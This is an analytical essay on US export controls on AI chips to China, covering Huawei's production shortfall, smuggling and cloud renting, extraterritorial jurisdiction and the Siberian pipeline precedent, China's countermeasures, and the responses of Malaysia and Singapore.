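Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The production figures strongly support the first claim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could remain around 1% until 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The controls on chipmaking machines and memory contribute directly to this gap.

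Black market prices are further evidence that buyers lack good alternatives. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as legal ones, according to Epoch AI.

The controls probably explain only part of the gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers, so supporters who credit them with all of it overstate their effect. American companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and would probably have had more chips under any rules. Comparisons of chip production also leave out renting, which until recently gave Chinese developers access to some of the best American hardware.

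If Huawei greatly exceeded Epoch AI's forecasts using Chinese-made memory, the central argument for the controls would be much weaker. A Chinese company serving as many demanding users as OpenAI, at a similar price and on domestic chips, would be even stronger evidence against that argument.

### The case that too much gets through

Smuggled and rented chips provide about 1.7 million of the 3.05 million H100 equivalents available to Chinese companies. If the 910Cs are also counted because they contain foreign parts, the share that got around the controls rises to as much as 72%. In its coverage of ByteDance, TechRepublic suggests that controls on shipments may do less than policymakers intend if Chinese companies can keep adding capacity through foreign partners.

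These figures show that the controls leaked badly, but the controls may still have had some effect, since Chinese companies had only about 15% of the world's AI computing power despite the leaks. Renting was also legal for ordinary customers until November 2026, so it reflects the gap in the old rules more than BIS's ability to enforce the new ones.

The rule's first real test will come after 17 February 2027, when operators need licences for their existing Chinese customers. If the price of rented chips then rises in China and developers delay new models, that would show that access abroad mattered and that the rule is having an effect. It would also count against the claim that leaks make controls pointless. That claim would be much stronger if ByteDance carries on as before through new intermediaries.

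### The case that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). These companies had mostly preferred Nvidia. By restricting Nvidia's sales, the US government gave Huawei customers, money and engineers who help improve its software. Hugging Face also links the controls to faster Chinese chip production.

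It is less clear that these orders have increased the number of chips Huawei can make. Its suppliers can barely keep up, and extra orders do not quickly fix the main shortages, which are of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing would probably protect demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules whatever the United States did, so Nvidia sales would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's production.

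Huawei will nearly double the number of AI chips it makes in 2026, but the computing power of chips sold worldwide is growing faster, by about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

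The argument that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by guaranteeing it customers is stronger over ten years than over two, because money and experience take time to produce better factories. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get around its lack of advanced machines, but the first Ascend chip made this way is not due until 2030. If Chinese HBM production is still far behind schedule in 2028 despite guaranteed customers, then a lack of demand was not holding Chinese chipmaking back, and the controls will have done little to speed it up.

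## How China, host countries and suppliers respond

Whether the controls last depends partly on foreign governments and companies. Governments can order their companies to ignore US rules, and companies can look for suppliers that use no American technology. Both have happened before, but so far those outside China have mostly complained about the AI chip controls rather than defied them.

### When a country may regulate foreigners abroad

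International law generally requires a country to have a recognised connection with the conduct it regulates. The table applies the most relevant grounds to the Johor example, in which a Taiwanese company sells a server to a data centre in Malaysia.

| Ground | What a country may regulate | The server bound for Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct inside its borders | Covers design work in California, but not manufacture in Taiwan or use in Malaysia |
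| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies anywhere | Covers the American chip designer, but not the Taiwanese or Malaysian companies |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with direct and substantial effects at home | Disputed, because the harm depends on what a later user does |
| Protection of security | Foreign conduct that threatens the state itself, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency | Disputed, because most users are commercial |

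The FDP rule is controversial because it claims US jurisdiction over a product wherever it goes. Many governments, including US allies, hold that goods and technology have no nationality, so American know-how used early in production gives Washington no authority over the foreigners who later own the product. The plant route is especially hard to defend because the product may contain nothing that was ever in the United States.

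US officials reply that foreign companies choose to use American technology, which can come with conditions, and often agree by contract to follow US export rules. They also cite national security, an argument that is stronger when the buyer has military links than when it is an online shop. Critics answer that even a binding contract with a company cannot give one government power over conduct in another country.

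US agents need Malaysia's permission to inspect a data centre in Johor, whatever the EAR require. Washington usually enforces the FDP rule by refusing further American supplies. Countries are generally free to refuse supplies, but no international court has decided whether the United States may use the threat of refusal to control foreigners' sales of foreign-made goods.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

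In the closest precedent, the US backed down. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers made turbines to General Electric's designs, so the ban affected contracts they had already signed.

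The European Community protested that the extension was unlawful, because neither territory nor nationality gave the United States authority over these companies. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying with the ban, and France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When Dresser France did so, the Commerce Department barred it from receiving American goods and technology. The parent company also cut off Dresser France's access to design data on a computer in Pittsburgh. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to deliver equipment meant for the Soviet Union, after finding that international law did not support the US ban.

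Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He presented this as part of an agreement with allies to tighten restrictions on their trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied joining one. The United States made no legal concessions. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

European governments won because they wanted the pipeline and had companies that could build it. Malaysia is in a much weaker position because, even if it orders a local company to ignore the EAR, it cannot make Nvidia or TSMC deliver more chips. Japan and the Netherlands have more power to obstruct the controls, but they share some US aims.

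### China's copy of the rule

On 9 October 2025, China's Commerce Ministry announced its own controls on foreign-made products. They covered rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. Noah Tan describes them as retaliation for the US affiliates rule, prompted partly by tariffs.

Under the Chinese rule, a foreign company needed a Chinese licence to ship certain rare earth products from one foreign country to another. The rule had two tests that closely resembled American ones:

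- **Content:** Listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of the product's value.
- **Technology:** The manufacturer used Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet making or recycling.

A magnet made in Japan and sold for $100 would meet the first test if it contained ten cents' worth of listed Chinese material. Under the American de minimis rule, with its usual 25% limit, the magnet would need more than $25 of controlled US content to fall under US controls. The second test worked like the technology route of the FDP rule. China planned to refuse most licence applications for military use and to review applications for making advanced chips case by case.

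The Chinese rule and the FDP rule differ in their purposes and thresholds, but they rest on the same idea of jurisdiction. US trade representative Jamieson Greer called the Chinese rule a "power grab", but anyone who defends the FDP rule by arguing that American technology helped to make a product will have trouble rejecting a similar Chinese claim over a magnet. China is also inconsistent, because it condemns American "long-arm jurisdiction" while claiming a similar power for itself.

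China suspended its rare earth rule in November 2025 as part of a one-year truce, before the rule's tests for foreign-made products were due to take effect. The suspension ran until 10 November 2026. The United States has extended its matching suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. Unless China has also extended its suspension, the rare earth rule is now in effect. Since April 2025, China has separately required licences for exports of seven rare earths from China itself, and that requirement stayed in force during the truce.

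The threat is credible even while the rule is suspended. Tan says China makes 93% of the world's magnets and can use this power again at any moment. China would have the same difficulty as BIS in tracing shipments between foreign countries, but it could punish a suspected violator by cutting off supplies.

### Chinese laws against compliance

A foreign company that obeys the EAR may break Chinese law. Rules issued in January 2021 let China's Commerce Ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' trade with other countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted that June, bars anyone from carrying out or assisting "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

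Suppose a Norwegian data centre company cannot get a US licence and ends its contract with a Shenzhen customer before the February 2027 deadline. The customer could sue in China, arguing that the US restriction is discriminatory because it depends on where a company has its headquarters. If the Norwegian company had no assets in China, it could probably ignore the judgment. TSMC and Samsung would have much more to lose because they have factories there. BIS has similar trouble punishing a company with nothing in the United States.

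Beijing has used these powers selectively. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry warned that companies could break the law by following US guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, which had found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor, on its "unreliable entity list" and barred Chinese organisations from dealing with the company. Punishing TSMC would be riskier, because many Chinese companies still need its older manufacturing processes.

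### The warning of November 2026

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the remote access rule on 17 November, the day after BIS released it. The ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

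This was a stronger response than in June, when BIS issued its guidance on Chinese companies abroad. The Commerce Ministry asked the United States at that time to end its "discriminatory measures" but did not threaten countermeasures (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In November it threatened countermeasures but did not say what they would be (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

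China is also preparing controls on what its own AI companies send abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft from 16 October that covers 23 technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

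The draft treats remote use much as BIS did in its 2009 opinion. A Shanghai developer could therefore serve Malaysian customers from China without a Chinese licence, but might need one to run the same restricted model on rented chips in Johor. The Johor data centre could also need a US licence. If China adopts the draft, both governments could restrict the same arrangement for opposite reasons.

Beijing also limits purchases of American chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Tan says Beijing gave the offer of H200s a lukewarm response and increasingly requires Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips. Permission to buy American chips is a weaker bargaining tool for Washington when Beijing discourages the purchases.

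### Malaysia's permits and their limits

Southeast Asian governments have tried to attract both American and Chinese technology companies. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, describes their professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal to investors. Malaysia gained most from this policy and is now the most exposed. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

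Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. A smuggler who takes chips to China without a permit breaks Malaysian law, so Malaysian officers can act without enforcing the EAR. The permit requirement does not affect renting access to the chips, because they stay in Malaysia. Teoh reports that Malaysia has no import licence for AI chips and does not require data centres to disclose their end users.

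Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that "We do not even know who is importing these chips". He asked Washington for a list of buyers so that Malaysia could register the chips and monitor whether they left the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). The United States may not have a complete list either, since direct shipments from Taiwan leave no US export record. Malaysia could get much of the information itself by requiring importers to register.

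Malaysia's government has nevertheless told data centres to follow the November rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that officials planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally explained its requirements.

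Malaysia went further than US law after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), the government had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services. If operators obey, the listed companies could lose the buildings and electricity they need to run the chips they already have.

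Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also set limits on this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted conditions on American companies but rejected similar ones on companies from China and elsewhere. He said the American condition requires chips made in Malaysia by US companies to go only to the United States. The November rule has no such requirement, so he may have been describing separate trade talks or may have misunderstood the rule. His statement leaves it unclear how far Malaysia would help stop a Chinese company from renting computing power.

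On 6 December Anwar said that Malaysia was still negotiating and that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen its case. He had raised the matter with Singapore and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

### Singapore's offer and the other three countries

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to help American officials with checks (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1% of its chips were used there. Most of the chips behind that revenue went directly to other countries, so the licence requirement for chips shipped to Singapore affects far less hardware than one would expect from the revenue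 figure.

A week later, the prime minister said that the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". He added that Singapore had not received all the information about Megaspeed that it had requested from the United States (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry had similar complaints about the US Justice Department and the FBI, especially over the Super Micro case. The US agencies may have wanted to protect their criminal investigations, but Singapore cannot easily prosecute a false declaration without evidence of where the servers went.

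Indonesia and Thailand agreed in 2025 trade frameworks with Washington to cooperate on export controls, but were still put on the list of five countries. Their governments have been less prominent in the dispute than those of Malaysia and Singapore. Brazil has an interest in Chinese demand because TikTok announced a data centre project there in December 2025 worth more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion). The November rule's exception for recommender systems could cover much of TikTok's work, but it does not remove the separate licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Brazil.

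The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions, which would be particularly costly for Malaysia. Anwar put Malaysia's exports to the United States at 100 billion ringgit, or about $24 billion. Mustaffa reports that the United States was also the country's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with approved investments of about 60 billion ringgit, compared with China's 38 billion.

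The threat gives Malaysia a good reason to investigate smugglers. But "tolerate" is a vague standard, and a government that lacks information about buyers may look much like one that ignores them. Punishing Malaysia for failing to find chips that US investigators also missed would increase resentment without improving enforcement.

### Removing American technology

A company can try to escape US jurisdiction by removing American parts, but the FDP rule makes this much harder. For example, after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, the company released a version of its Mate 30 phone in which a teardown found no American parts. This helped under the de minimis rule, but not under the FDP rule that BIS widened the next year.

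Foreign buyers were willing to pay for satellites with fewer American restrictions when the United States tightened earlier export controls. In 1999 it put commercial satellites under its strict controls on military exports. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then sold satellites advertised as free of the controlled American parts, although they turned out to contain some. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, estimated that US manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, but export rules did not cause all of that loss.

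For advanced chips, companies can replace some American inputs more easily than others:

- **Ordinary components:** European and Asian companies make many of the power chips, connectors and controllers that a server needs.
- **Older chipmaking processes:** Chinese toolmakers can supply many of the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring factories to use at least 50% domestic equipment when adding capacity.
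- **The most advanced processes:** American design software and American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers are much harder to replace. Even ASML's most advanced printing machines use a light source developed in California.

A factory also needs months or years to test each replacement machine and adjust its production process. To escape the FDP rule, it would have to replace every essential American machine. Chinese factories have to try anyway, since they may lose access to American equipment. TSMC and Samsung have little reason to try while their largest customers are American and the controls don't affect most of their business.

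A data centre operator that buys Huawei chips may still be subject to US law. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were probably made in violation of the EAR, so anyone using them without permission risked punishment. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to install 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. The episode suggests that political pressure from Washington can matter as much as the law.

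### Lost sales and the demand for Nvidia chips

American companies have lost sales because of the controls. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after Washington restricted its H20 chip, and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the following quarter. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company, though he was lobbying for permission to sell there and had an interest in a high figure. Before Washington suspended the affiliates rule, the chip equipment company Applied Materials expected the rule to cost it about $600 million in its 2026 financial year.

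In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. They found that these suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value around the announcements. Many ended their relationships with Chinese customers, and the researchers found no sign that they quickly replaced them with customers elsewhere.

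Those results come mostly from before the AI boom. Nvidia's data centre business now brings in more than $100 billion a quarter, so even $50 billion a year from China would be only about 12% of its current annual rate. As long as customers elsewhere will buy every chip the factories can make, a lost Chinese sale mostly changes who receives the chip. Nvidia would lose much more if demand weakened or if Chinese developers got used to Huawei's software and never came back.

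Earlier forecasts of commercial damage have proved too pessimistic for the American industry as a whole. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that US chip companies could lose eight percentage points of world market share within three to five years if restrictions on trade with China continued. Their share was still about half in 2024, according to the industry's own figures. The AI boom accounts for much of this, so US companies may have lost Chinese customers as predicted but gained business elsewhere that the forecast did not anticipate.

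Host countries are already bearing more direct costs. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, with delays of up to six months expected. YTL Power, whose group had links to a Megaspeed affiliate, lost 5.5 billion ringgit in market value in a few days. This was before BIS issued the November rule, so investors were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to the controls they expected.

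Many Chinese customers have reserved computing power under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. Operators that borrowed against those contracts could get into financial trouble if they cannot get US licences. One former data centre manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might not be built. He added that operators often reserve more electricity than they need. Malaysia's 117 projects would together need up to about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the existing capacity, so many might never have been built anyway.

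Nvidia already required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, Teoh reports. That limit was far looser than the new rule. A partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, with a combined TPP more than six times the 12 million that now triggers a licence requirement.

Tan warns that costly checks on customers may encourage operators to buy Chinese chips instead, but he also notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export. For the next year or two, a Malaysian operator that loses access to Nvidia chips is more likely to leave its halls empty than to fill them with Ascend chips. That could change quickly if Chinese production grows faster than Chinese demand.

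### Acting alone or with allies

Washington can act much faster alone than with its allies. BIS released the November rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan's matching controls did not begin until July 2023 and the Dutch ones until that September. China used the interval to buy machines. Its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, though some of these deliveries filled earlier orders for older types of machine.

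Allied controls can cover things that the FDP rule cannot. The Dutch government can restrict a machine with no American technology in it, or stop Dutch engineers from repairing one in China. It can also search companies' offices and prosecute their managers. The US can claim jurisdiction over a Dutch machine only by tracing its technology or chips to the US, and BIS would need Dutch help to investigate.

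Unilateral and agreed controls also give companies different incentives. If the United States acts alone, a Dutch manufacturer can gain sales by removing American technology. If the Netherlands has the same control, the manufacturer gains nothing by doing so, because its own government will still require a licence. Agreed controls are therefore likely to last longer, if both governments keep supporting them. But they need repeated negotiation, and a reluctant government can delay or weaken them.

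BIS combined the two approaches in December 2024 by exempting Japanese and Dutch equipment makers. It could withdraw the exemptions if either government relaxed its own controls.

Malaysia and Singapore have no comparable exemption for AI chips. Washington could offer one if they registered imported chips, required data centres to identify large customers and allowed regular inspections. Singapore's talks on "trusted access" could lead to such an exemption. Malaysia would find it harder to agree, because its data centres could lose much of their Chinese business if its controls matched Washington's. But Malaysia already faces part of that loss, and an exemption would at least let its own companies buy advanced chips again without a licence for each sale.
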